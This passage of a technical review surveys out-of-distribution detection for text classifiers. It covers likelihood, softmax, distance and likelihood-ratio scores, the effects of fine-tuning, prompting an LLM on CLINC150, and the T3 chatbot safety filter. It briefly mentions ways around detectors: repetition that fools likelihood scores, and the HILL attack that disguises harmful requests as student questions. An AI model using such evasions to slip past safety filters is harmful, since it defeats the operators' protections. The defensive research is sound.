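| IMDb | SST-2 | 96.9% | 82.6% | −6.3 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 77.9% | 67.1% | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9% | 85.9% | −9.3 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 86.6% | 61.8% | −5.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6% | 78.7% | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7% | 75.6% | −12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2% | 45.1% | +6.9 |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4% | 55.5% | +2.2 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7% | 56.1% | −4.4 |
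| MNLI | RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% | −8.3 |

MSP did better on both pairs with new classes, and likelihood did better on 11 of the 12 pairs with a new source. Across those 12 pairs, likelihood averaged 87.9% and MSP 67.4%.

Changes in accuracy help explain the low MSP results. From SST-2 to Yelp, RoBERTa's accuracy rose by 0.6 points, and MSP scored 57.5%, little better than guessing. Arora and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated classifier is confident about unfamiliar text that it labels correctly, so its confidence does not distinguish that text from familiar text. From SNLI to RTE, accuracy fell by 22.6 points and MSP reached 78.7%.

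That fall in accuracy also conflicts with the assumptions. If only background features had changed, and RoBERTa had not used them, its accuracy would have stayed the same. Either the move from SNLI to RTE also changed semantic features, or RoBERTa had learned to use background features, or both.

Since paired datasets differ in many ways, Arora and colleagues also ran two experiments that controlled the size of the shift. For background shift, they appended Wikipedia text to some SST-2 excerpts and online comments to others, and treated the excerpts with comments as OOD. As they increased the length of the added text from 25 to 200 words, likelihood got better at separating the two groups, and it responded more strongly than MSP did.

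The semantic shift experiment started with 40 news categories as ID and moved them to the OOD side ten at a time. MSP improved as the number of unfamiliar categories grew. Some of that improvement could come from the classifier having fewer categories to tell apart, which may make it more confident about the headlines it still covers.

### Examples written to fool a classifier

Arora and colleagues also tested both scores on challenge datasets, which researchers build to expose particular weaknesses. One consists of IMDb reviews that crowd workers edited as little as possible to reverse their sentiment. The other seven test classifiers trained on MNLI to judge whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The table gives the AUROCs.

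| Challenge data | Type of shift | Likelihood | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews with the verdict reversed | Semantic | 53.5% | 63.7% |
| HANS: shared words, but no entailment | Background | 98.3% | 55.0% |
| "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Background | 44.5% | 60.5% |
| "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Background | 42.4% | 61.7% |
| "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Background | 19.6% | 51.6% |
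| A spelling error in one word of the premise | Background | 43.9% | 57.7% |
| Antonyms | Semantic | 4.5% | 55.3% |
| Numerical reasoning | Semantic | 27.5% | 75.8% |

A simple classifier trained on word counts from both sources reached at least 97% on all seven MNLI sets, so the differences were detectable. Arora and colleagues give three reasons why the detectors missed so many of them.

In ordinary inference data, a hypothesis that shares most of its words with the premise usually follows from it, and a classifier can learn to rely on this overlap. HANS contains pairs for which the rule fails. To take an invented example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". The classifier still relies on the overlap and is confident in the wrong answer, which keeps MSP near 50%. HANS sentences come from templates, and their unusual syntax made them easy to detect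 with GPT-2.

Likelihood in turn misses small changes. Adding "and true is true" to a hypothesis changes only a few tokens, so the average likelihood per token barely changes. This should leave the AUROC near 50%. The measured values were a little lower, so GPT-2 assigned slightly higher likelihood to the altered pairs than to the originals.

Repetition distorts the score much more. An antonym example repeats a sentence but replaces one word with its opposite, as in "The shop opens early on Monday" and "The shop opens late on Monday". After processing the premise, a language model can predict nearly every word of the hypothesis. Suppose an ordinary pair has 20 tokens with a typical probability of 1/50 each, which gives a score of −3.91. In a repetitive pair, the ten tokens of the premise have the same probability, nine tokens of the hypothesis have a probability of 0.9, and the antonym has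 a probability of 1/1,000. This pair scores −2.35, so it looks more familiar than the ordinary pair despite the surprising word.

This is how an AUROC can fall to 4.5%, which means the antonym example scored higher than an ordinary MNLI pair in about 95 of every 100 comparisons. Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use repetition to get text past a detector based on likelihood. Flagging unusually high scores as well as low ones would catch many of these examples, but also legitimate repetitive messages, such as a customer's ticket that quotes the shop's previous reply.

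### Where the division into two kinds breaks down

Arora and colleagues say that the challenge data require a better framework than their simplified division of features. Uppaal and colleagues nevertheless adopted the same division in 2023. HANS is hard to fit into this division. Arora and colleagues count it as a background shift because of its templates, yet they attribute MSP's failure to word overlap, which they describe as a spurious semantic feature. Overlap predicted the label in the training data but not in the new data, so it doesn't fit a fixed list of semantic and background features.

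The reversed film reviews are also hard to categorize. They are ordinary English about films, and each correct label is one the classifier was trained to assign. Arora and colleagues call them a semantic shift because the editing changed which features go with which label. Under Zhou and colleagues' narrower definition of OOD, a detector should accept them.

Larger classifiers complicate this because they may respond to background features. When Arora and colleagues used larger models, MSP rose from 67.1% to 74.5% on the pair from IMDb to Yelp, while likelihood fell from 77.9% to 75.5%. They speculate that the larger classifier's embeddings had captured some of the background. On the news classes, both scores changed by less than two points.

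This evidence comes from a single pair with a new source, and MSP results for the same pair can vary considerably between studies. Baran and colleagues measured 76.0% for MSP from IMDb to Yelp with RoBERTa-base, nearly nine points above Arora and colleagues' figure for their smaller model. That difference is larger than the gain from the larger classifier, and it brings MSP within two points of the 77.9% that Arora and colleagues measured for likelihood.

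The disagreement is about twice as large for classifiers trained on SST-2. Baran and colleagues reported MSP scores of 83.2% on IMDb and 75.7% on Yelp, while Arora and colleagues reported 66.2% and 57.5%. Likelihood still scores much higher, at 97.9% and 98.7%. The general pattern therefore seems more reliable than any single MSP figure, and a ten-point gap between papers may come from how each team trained its classifier.

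### Subtracting the background

A developer who only wants to detect new classes may prefer a likelihood score that ignores style. Ren, Liu and colleagues proposed such a score in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), before Arora and colleagues tested likelihood on text. They were working on bacterial DNA, where a classifier trained on known bacteria will receive sequences from undiscovered ones. The likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its proportion of the letters G and C, so a sequence from an unknown class could get a high likelihood because of that proportion alone.

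Ren and colleagues assume that each position in an input belongs either to the background or to a semantic part that is specific to the ID data. In text, common function words would be background and content words semantic. They train one model on the ID data and a second, the background model, on copies in which they have randomly replaced some of the letters, usually 10% to 20%. The changes destroy the distinctive patterns but preserve the overall statistics. The detection score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods:

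s(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels and only the semantic part remains.

The table applies this to three invented messages to the ticket router. It assumes each word is one token and that both models give the same probability to everything except the last word. In each message, the background model gives the last word a probability of 1/1,000.

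| Message | Probability of the other words | Last word, ID model | Likelihood per token | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my parcel | 1/500 | 1/10 | −2.13 | 4.6 |
| Where is my visa | 1/500 | 1/10,000 | −3.86 | −2.3 |
| Kindly advise the whereabouts of my parcel | 1/1,000,000,000,000 | 1/10 | −4.28 | 4.6 |

The formal delivery ticket has a lower likelihood than the visa question because its phrasing is rare. The ratio is the same for both delivery tickets and lower for the visa question.

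On Ren and colleagues' DNA data, the ratio raised the AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%. The gain was larger on images. When they trained a model on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, the AUROC rose from 8.9% to 99.4%. Black background pixels had dominated the likelihood in these pictures. Ren and colleagues did not test the method on text.

The method depends on the background model. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objects that the developer has to choose two settings for it, and that both models must capture the background equally well. Ren and colleagues chose the settings using OOD examples from a different source than their test data, although they report that artificial examples can serve instead. *Resultant* (2024) shows that, if success is measured by the gap between the average ID and OOD scores, the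 ratio improves on plain likelihood only when the background model assigns a higher average log-likelihood to the OOD inputs than to the ID inputs, which is not guaranteed.

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets the ratio more generally, treating the background model as a stand-in for the unknown distribution of OOD inputs. The ratio then tests whether an input is more likely to have come from the ID data or from that stand-in, so the quality of the result depends on how well the developer guessed what inputs would arrive.

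The choice of background model also determines whether style cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Ren and colleagues train theirs on altered ID data, so it captures the usual style of that data, which then cancels. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a general pretrained language model as the background model and a copy fine-tuned on ID text as the ID model. Fine-tuning makes the copy better at predicting both the style and the topics of ID text, so the ratio can respond to a shift in either.

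Zhang and colleagues trained their model on newsgroup posts and used SST-2 excerpts as OOD text. With Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023, plain likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.8%, but the ratio reached 100%. This gap overstates the ratio's benefit, because Zhang and colleagues say likelihood failed because the excerpts were much shorter than the posts, and Arora and colleagues had already solved a similar problem by dividing by length. On CLINC150, the ratio raised the AUROC from 82.1% to 91.7%, but Mahalanobis distance, which uses the intent labels, reached 98.2%.

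The ratio can also do worse than plain likelihood. With a model trained only on legitimate text messages, likelihood detected spam with an AUROC of 96.0%, while the ratio reached 86.6%. Spammers misspell words on purpose, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this breaks their assumption that OOD text is natural language. A general language model also assigns the misspellings low probability, so taking the ratio cancels part of the signal. On Enron emails, however, the ratio reached 99.1% and likelihood only 72.1%.

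### Fine-tuning helps with topics and hurts with style

Arora and colleagues left out scores based on distances between embeddings. Chen, Yang and colleagues included them in a similar comparison in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023), with four pairs for each kind of shift. The background shifts were between IMDb and SST-2, and between tweets and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. For semantic shift, they held out classes from two news datasets and used two datasets of requests to dialogue systems.

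Their averages fit the earlier pattern. Likelihood beat MSP on background shift, with an AUROC of 74.3% against 65.5%, but lost on semantic shift, 61.0% against 77.8%. Distance scores did better than either, but which kind of shift they detected depended on whether the embeddings came from RoBERTa before or after fine-tuning. The table gives the average FPR95 (lower is better).

| Score | Background shift | Semantic shift |
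|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.9% | 56.9% |
| Likelihood | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance, before fine-tuning | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance, after fine-tuning | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| K-nearest-neighbour distance, before fine-tuning | 28.7% | 63.9% |
| K-nearest-neighbour distance, after fine-tuning | 81.0% | 32.8% |
| GNOME, a combination of both Mahalanobis distances | 36.9% | 36.1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning draws the texts of each class together, which leaves unfamiliar classes outside the clusters, but discards general information about language that would reveal an unfamiliar style. They tested this while fine-tuning RoBERTa on SST-2. At several stages, they trained simple classifiers to predict from the embeddings how long a sentence was and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning continued, RoBERTa got better at its task, but both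 classifiers became less accurate, and so did the detection of IMDb reviews.

To test whether one of these parallel trends caused the other, Chen and colleagues also tried training methods that preserve more of the original embeddings. The most effective of these, which trains the final layer before adjusting the rest of the model, lowered the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance on background shift from 81.0% to 60.3%. It also raised the FPR95 on semantic shift from 33.9% to 41.6%, as one would expect if the two goals compete.

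The background averages combine very different results for reviews and toxic comments. IMDb reviews are so much longer than SST-2 excerpts that a detector can separate them by length. Mahalanobis distance with the original embeddings had an FPR95 below 2% on this pair, whichever of the two the classifier was trained on. On toxic comments, its FPR95 was 44.4% for a classifier trained on tweets and 73.7% for one trained on Wikipedia comments. Likelihood beat MSP on average only because of the reviews. On the toxic-comment pairs, it accepted 94.5% and 96.8% of the OOD text, slightly more than MSP did, so a new style alone is not enough for likelihood to succeed.

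GNOME is Chen and colleagues' attempt to cover both kinds of shift without knowing which will occur. It computes the Mahalanobis distance D_pre from the original embeddings and D_ft from the fine-tuned ones. The two are on different scales, so GNOME subtracts the average distance μ of ID validation texts from each, divides by their standard deviation σ, and takes the mean:

s(x) = −½ × ((D_pre − μ_pre)/σ_pre + (D_ft − μ_ft)/σ_ft)

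A text in a strange style might be four standard deviations farther away than usual in the original embeddings but at an average distance in the fine-tuned ones. GNOME averages the two, so the text scores −½ × (4 + 0) = −2, whereas the original embeddings alone would give −4. This is why GNOME does slightly worse than the better of the two distances on each kind of shift. Over all eight pairs, its FPR95 was 36.5%, compared with 44.6% for the best single method. GNOME requires running the original model alongside the fine-tuned one.

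The results depend on the pretrained model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GNOME's FPR95 on background shift was 36.9% with RoBERTa-base, 54.1% with RoBERTa-large, and 65.4% with BERT.

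## How far pretrained and large language models solve the problem

Pretraining alone can be enough to tell one source of text from another. Uppaal and colleagues cite Hendrycks and colleagues' 2020 paper among the evidence that RoBERTa's varied pretraining data makes it a good detector. They went further by skipping fine-tuning and, using distances between the original model's embeddings, reached an FPR95 of 0% on most of their tests. These results strongly support the view that better models make OOD detection easy, but the method failed almost completely on one test in the same paper.

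### Detection without fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues took embeddings from RoBERTa-base and scored new texts by k-nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) or Mahalanobis distance. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on the ID data for ten epochs (passes through the training set) and applied the same two scores. The table gives the FPR95 of each version, and the last two columns show ordinary fine-tuning.

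| ID data | OOD data | KNN, original | Mahalanobis, original | KNN, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | SST-2 excerpts | 0% | 0% | 15.5% | 8.7% |
| Newsgroup posts | MNLI sentence pairs | 0% | 0% | 26.3% | 16.6% |
| Newsgroup posts | RTE sentence pairs | 0% | 0% | 41.0% | 28.5% |
| Newsgroup posts | IMDb reviews | 1.9% | 1.2% | 29.2% | 20.6% |
| Newsgroup posts | Photo captions | 0% | 0% | 26.4% | 17.5% |
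| Newsgroup posts | HuffPost news | 0% | 0% | 33.9% | 23.4% |
| Newsgroup posts | CLINC150 out-of-scope queries | 0% | 0% | 24.7% | 18.9% |
| IMDb reviews | SST-2 excerpts | 21.0% | 0.4% | 74.1% | 61.8% |

Uppaal and colleagues also tried other ways of fine-tuning. Supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of each class together and pushes different classes apart, worked best on the RTE pairs. It reduced the FPR95 to 24.8%, still far from the original model's 0%. The gap was smaller in other tests, where a contrastive method that Zhou and colleagues had proposed, combined with Mahalanobis distance, accepted only 0.5% of the photo captions and 0.5% of the out-of-scope queries.

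Most of these tests are easy because newsgroup posts look nothing like photo captions or one-line requests to an assistant. Arora and colleagues had shown that simple word counts can separate several pairs of sources almost perfectly, so an FPR95 of 0% shows that RoBERTa's original embeddings preserve differences that a much simpler model might also find. It is more surprising that ten epochs of fine-tuning hide so many of these differences.

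Only the last row tests a change of source alone, with the same classes, and its reviews and excerpts differ greatly in length. The original embeddings did much worse on Chen and colleagues' toxic-comment pairs, so "near perfect", from the title of Uppaal and colleagues' paper, is too strong a description of their performance on background shifts in general.

### One cluster for each source

In the original embeddings, the texts from each dataset form a single cluster. Uppaal and colleagues used the angles between embeddings to measure how tight these clusters are. The average embeddings of two newsgroups were only about 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical post was 4.3 degrees from its own group's average. The original RoBERTa therefore barely separates a post about hockey from one about cryptography, but it places both among the newsgroup posts, away from the photo captions.

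Fine-tuning breaks up this cluster. After ten epochs, the newsgroup averages were about 92 degrees apart, and a typical post was 14 degrees from its own group's average. An RTE sentence pair belongs to none of the groups, but the fine-tuned model still moves it towards the groups it most resembles. It ends up between their clusters, where distance separates it less clearly from familiar text.

The choice of neighbour in KNN provides further evidence. In the fine-tuned models, KNN worked well when it measured the distance to a fairly close neighbour, but got worse once it used the 400th to 600th closest. A newsgroup has about that many training posts, so even a familiar post's more distant neighbours have to come from other groups. KNN showed no such decline in the original model, as one would expect if all the posts lie in one cluster.

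### New topics from a familiar source

To test OOD detection within a single source, Uppaal and colleagues divided the HuffPost news categories into two sets and treated one as OOD, keeping similar categories, such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture", in the same set. The original model had an FPR95 of 84.5% with KNN. Mahalanobis distance did worse, with an FPR95 of 93.9% and an AUROC of 55.0%, little better than guessing.

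Here, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the FPR95 of KNN to 48.9%, and fine-tuning with supervised contrastive learning lowered it to 46.5%. Before fine-tuning, the embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar news topics overlapped almost completely. On average, an unfamiliar item was only 0.14 degrees farther from its nearest category than a familiar item was from its own. One epoch of ordinary fine-tuning increased that difference to about 12 degrees.

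The support-ticket router would have the same problem. Distances in the original RoBERTa would probably expose "The film drags in its second half", which is unlike anything a customer would send to an online shop. "Do you have vacancies in the warehouse?" is harder to detect because it has the length, tone and some of the vocabulary of an ordinary ticket. Recognising that it fits none of the three teams requires information about which differences between tickets matter to the router. The labels provide that information and pretraining does not, but even after fine-tuning on labels, nearly half of the unfamiliar news items still passed.

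### When to stop fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early, because distance scores generally got worse at detecting new sources as training continued. The table shows when this advice works, using their results at individual epochs for Mahalanobis distance with ordinary fine-tuning. The row for zero epochs is the model before fine-tuning, which has not learned to classify.

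| Epochs | Accuracy on IMDb | FPR95, SST-2 excerpts | Accuracy on familiar news | FPR95, new news topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.4% | 5.0% | 93.9% |
| 1 | 93.8% | 25.4% | 74.5% | 62.6% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 34.4% | 84.2% | 54.7% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 61.8% | 89.0% | 47.9% |

One epoch is clearly the right choice for the film-review classifier, because the next nine add only 0.1 points of accuracy and more than double the share of excerpts that the detector misses. The news classifier needs the extra training both to classify familiar topics and to recognise new ones, and stopping after one epoch would lower its accuracy by 14.5 points. These results agree with Chen and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning helps a detector with new classes but discards information about style.

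One way to keep that information is to leave RoBERTa unchanged and train only a final layer on top of it. Uppaal and colleagues found that the resulting newsgroup classifier was too weak. The best version reached 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

A larger trainable part may do better. Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), in *DROID*, combine two frozen sentence encoders, one for general text and one adapted beforehand to unlabelled text from the system's own domain. They train a small network of about 1.5 million parameters on top, with an extra class for out-of-scope requests. Half of the examples for that class are general questions from a public dataset. The other half are artificial embeddings, each a mixture of embeddings h_α and h_β from two different intents:

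h_OOS = θ × h_β + (1 − θ) × h_α

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. Mixing a billing ticket with a returns ticket gives a point between the two classes, which is also where Uppaal and colleagues found OOD texts after fine-tuning. But a legitimate complaint that concerns both teams may lie there too, so training on these mixtures could teach the network to reject it. Rashwan and colleagues report that their method improves F1 for unknown intents by 8% to 20% over earlier methods on CLINC150, Banking77 and StackOverflow.

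### Do larger language models remove the limit?

The models discussed so far are small by current standards, with about 125 million parameters in RoBERTa-base. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* studied the much larger LLaMA family. According to Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) in *Trust The Typical*, that study found that large models spread their embeddings evenly in all directions, whereas earlier models crowd theirs into a narrow cone. They argue that an even spread makes simple distance scores effective. An even spread is apparently not essential, since the original RoBERTa kept newsgroup posts within a few degrees of one another and still separated them from other sources.

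The likelihood ratio that Zhang and colleagues proposed can also detect OOD text. It compares a text's likelihood under a language model fine-tuned on ID text with its likelihood under the original model. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) tested this ratio on the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They compared it with their own detector, which uses the model's internal activations and requires no fine-tuning of the model.

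Their detector relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates the activations of one layer into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as business acquisitions or software updates. For each text, Shaheen and Mendelson average the features over all tokens, remove those that are common in every kind of text, and keep the ten strongest at each layer. They then estimate from ID texts how likely feature i at one layer is to be followed by feature j at the next:

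p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

C(i, j) is the number of ID texts in which features i and j are both active, and N(i) is the sum of C(i, j) over all j. D is the number of features, about 16,000, and α is a small constant that keeps unseen transitions from having zero probability. The detection score is the average logarithm of this probability over all active pairs and layers.

For example, suppose a feature for parcels is active in 300 support tickets. Each ticket has ten active features at the next layer, so N(i) is 3,000. If α is 0.01, a transition that occurs in all 300 tickets has a probability of 300.01/3,160, or 9.5%. A transition that occurs in none of them has a probability of about 0.0003%, so a text with many such transitions gets a low score.

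The table gives the AUROC of both detectors. For new sources, the ID data were newsgroup posts, and the figures are averages over four OOD datasets: SST-2, MNLI, RTE and IMDb. AG News has four categories of news, and Shaheen and Mendelson treated each in turn as ID and the other three as OOD. The remaining tests use requests to dialogue systems.

| OOD text | Features, 2B | Features, 9B | Ratio, 2B | Ratio, 9B |
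|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sources | 96.3% | 97.6% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| AG News, other categories | 92.0% | 85.3% | 76.5% | 75.3% |
| ROSTD | 95.3% | 94.5% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| SNIPS | 97.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| CLINC150 | 73.9% | 83.6% | 86.6% | 84.9% |

The ratio was almost perfect on new sources, as distances in the original RoBERTa had been, but much less reliable on new news categories. Both detectors did worse with the larger Gemma on three of the four tests that kept the source the same, although the feature detector improved by nearly ten points on CLINC150.

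Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the feature detector's poor result on CLINC150 to the dataset's intents being narrower than the autoencoder's features. Many intents activate the same features, and the intents together cover so many transitions that an unsupported request rarely produces an unusual one. They consider this a basic limit of detectors that model a text's path through such features. The 9-billion-parameter model reduced the problem but did not remove it.

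These detectors may do worse because neither uses the intent labels. Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa, a far smaller model than Gemma, was trained on those labels and reached 98.4% on CLINC150 with Mahalanobis distance. The two studies differ in other ways too, so labels may not account for the whole gap.

Some mistakes on near-OOD text also come from the labels. When Shaheen and Mendelson used business news as ID, the science and technology articles that the detector scored as most familiar were mainly about company earnings and markets. One that began "Intel Posts Higher Profit, Sales" counts as OOD only because AG News labels it as technology, and a human editor might well have put it under business. A perfect AUROC on such data would partly measure how well the detector reproduces arbitrary labeling decisions.

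### Asking a language model directly

A developer can also list the supported intents in a prompt and ask a language model to choose one or answer "out of scope". Unlike the ticket router, the model has an option for requests that fit no class. The prompt also describes what the system supports, so the model does not have to infer this from examples.

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, tested this approach on CLINC150 with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. They gave it the list of intents but no example queries. They compared it with a RoBERTa-base model they had fine-tuned on 15,250 labelled queries, 250 of which were out of scope and formed a 151st class.

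| Measure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on supported requests | 89.2% | 96.0% |
| Out-of-scope requests caught (recall) | 85.6% | 58.1% |
| F1 for out-of-scope requests | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Precision, calculated from recall and F1 | 84% | 98% |

Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are out of scope. It follows from the other two measures:

precision = (F1 × recall) / (2 × recall − F1)

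Haiku's precision is 0.850 × 0.856 / (1.712 − 0.850), or about 84%, so about one in six of its flags was a false alarm, compared with one in fifty for RoBERTa. The test set contains 4,500 supported and 1,000 out-of-scope requests, so readers can convert the percentages into approximate numbers of requests.

| Outcome | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, correct intent | 4,014 | 4,320 |
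| Supported, flagged as out of scope | 158 | 11 |
| Supported, wrong in another way | 328 | 169 |
| Out of scope, flagged | 856 | 581 |
| Out of scope, accepted | 144 | 419 |

Haiku let through 275 fewer out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa but raised 147 more false alarms. It also gave some other kind of wrong answer to 159 more supported requests. A developer who looked only at out-of-scope recall would miss both disadvantages.

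The two systems had almost the same overall accuracy, 88.5% for Haiku and 89.1% for RoBERTa, and the difference was not statistically significant. This near-tie depends on the test set, in which 18% of requests are out of scope. If q is the share of such requests, each system's accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on supported requests + q × recall

By this formula, Haiku is more accurate than RoBERTa only if more than about 20% of requests are out of scope. If 5% were out of scope, RoBERTa would handle 94.1% of all requests correctly and Haiku 89.0%.

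RoBERTa's low recall may also be due more to the extra class than to the model. In 2019, Larson and colleagues' BERT caught a similar share of out-of-scope requests, 59.2%, with an extra class and 250 out-of-scope training examples. Podolskiy and colleagues instead used a threshold on a detection score. With the threshold set to accept 95% of supported requests, their RoBERTa caught 87.5% of out-of-scope requests using maximum softmax probability (MSP) and 92.7% using Mahalanobis distance. Haiku caught 85.6% while accepting about 96.5% of supported requests. These figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that a small fine-tuned model with a good detection score can match Haiku on this dataset.

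Prompting has a clearer advantage when the list of classes changes. Rodrigues and Vas split CLINC150's intents between two imaginary apps, 75 each. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the first app, classified 96.8% of that app's requests correctly but none of the second app's, because its final layer had no weights for the new intents. Haiku, prompted with the relevant app's list of intents, scored 94.3% on the first and 93.9% on the second. An online shop that opened a fourth support team could add it to the prompt immediately, whereas a fine-tuned ticket router would need new labelled tickets and retraining.

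Haiku also coped well with a background shift caused by speech recognition. Rodrigues and Vas turned 120 queries into synthetic speech, added noise and transcribed the recordings with the speech recogniser Whisper. At the highest noise level, Whisper got 28.9% of the words wrong on average. Haiku's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 92.5%, and the accuracy of a simple classifier based on word frequencies fell from 92.5% to 80.0%. The test did not include RoBERTa, so it does not show that a language model tolerates noise better than a fine-tuned encoder.

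On ATIS, an older collection of airline queries, Haiku was much less accurate than RoBERTa (84.1% against 95.9%). Part of the difference came from labels that combine two intents, such as flight and airfare, because Haiku often returned a sensible combination that was not on the official list.

The paper is a short preprint that tests one language model and one fine-tuned encoder on English data. Rodrigues and Vas write from experience with a commercial voice platform where each customer defines its own intents, which is the situation that most favours prompting. They expect larger models to change the figures but not the overall pattern. A stronger model might well have better precision, and examples in the prompt would probably help on ATIS.

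### Learning what safe prompts look like

Filters that protect chatbots usually learn from examples of harmful requests, so they can miss new kinds of attack. Ganguly and colleagues instead treat safe prompts as ID and harmful ones as OOD. Their detector, T3, trains on about 40,000 ordinary instructions and questions from public datasets and needs no harmful examples.

T3 computes embeddings with three pretrained encoders and draws a ball around each safe prompt, just large enough to reach its nearest neighbours among the other safe prompts. For a new prompt, it records whether any ball contains it and how many do. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, sized using the other prompts in the same batch, and records whether that ball contains any safe prompts and what share of them. This gives four numbers per encoder. A simple statistical model learns which combinations of the twelve numbers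 are normal for safe prompts, and T3 flags prompts with other combinations.

The table shows the share of safe prompts that T3 wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of the harmful ones, a version of FAR95. For each dataset, it lists the better result from T3's two statistical models and the best result from the safety filters and moderation services compared.

| Harmful text | T3 | Best competing filter |
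|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive posts | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson, hate speech | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments, toxic comments | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench, direct harmful requests | 15.8% | 66.5% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails, harmful requests | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| XSTest, requests near the line between safe and unsafe | 81.4% | 73.8% |

T3 was far ahead on some datasets and behind on others. Ganguly and colleagues claim that it reduces false alarms on OffensEval 37-fold compared with the best baseline, but they calculate this from the 75.2% false alarm rate of a filter called DuoGuard. Their own results include a lower rate, 51.7%, for Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity. Compared with that rate, the reduction is about 26-fold. On the Davidson dataset, it is about threefold.

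The sources of the text may explain part of T3's success. Ganguly and colleagues take the safe test prompts from the same collections as the training prompts, and the harmful text from other datasets. OffensEval consists of social media posts, which differ from instructions to a chatbot whether or not they are offensive. A detector could separate the two by source, as the original RoBERTa separated newsgroup posts from photo captions, and it would then flag a friendly post too. The tests in other languages have the same problem, because T3 learned only from English prompts and might treat a polite question in German as unusual.

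Results on OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, suggest that T3 does more than recognise sources. Its false-alarm rate there was 22.2%, lower than DuoGuard's 43.5% but higher than the 14.8% of Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta. The HILL attack disguises harmful requests as questions from a curious student. T3 also separated these from safe prompts, with an AUROC of 98%.

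T3 failed when safe and harmful text came from the same source. Ganguly and colleagues tested it on pairs of chatbot replies, treating the reply people preferred as safe and the one they rejected as harmful. The two replies often differed by only a few words, and even the preferred replies contained profanity. No method they tested did much better than guessing. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using T3 to screen for obvious outliers and passing borderline prompts to a model that can reason about the user's intent.

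## Are the flagged texts the ones the classifier gets wrong?

People flag unfamiliar text to prevent wrong answers, but a classifier may label that text correctly and still make mistakes on familiar text. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs as two related problems. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that OOD detection is a poor substitute for error detection.

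The table shows the four possible cases and what a perfect OOD detector does in each. The last column gives an example with 1,000 SST-2 excerpts and 1,000 Yelp reviews. In the example, a classifier trained on SST-2 labels 93.8% of the excerpts and 94.4% of the reviews correctly, the accuracies reported in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*.

| Input | Classifier's answer | Perfect OOD detector | Consequence | Texts |
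|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | Accepts | A correct answer goes out | 938 |
| Familiar | Wrong | Accepts | An error goes out | 62 |
| Unfamiliar | Right | Flags | A reviewer does unnecessary work | 944 |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | Flags | The reviewer can prevent an error | 56 |

The detector identifies the source of every text correctly, but it sends 944 correct answers to reviewers and lets through 62 of the classifier's 118 errors. The answers not sent to reviewers are 93.8% accurate, slightly below the classifier's 94.1% accuracy on all the texts.

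A perfect error detector would flag the 118 errors and nothing else. Guérin and colleagues call this goal out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right. If a developer replaces the classifier, the scope changes and so do the texts that need flagging, even though the source of each text stays the same.

Errors are also easier to define than unfamiliarity. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the photographs became OOD, but anyone with the labels can check which answers were wrong.

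### Simulating a perfect detector

Guérin and colleagues measured how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They could simulate this detector because they knew which dataset each image came from. They paired each of three in-distribution datasets with nine OOD datasets: three with new classes, three with blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three with adversarial attacks. With two networks, this gave 54 tests.

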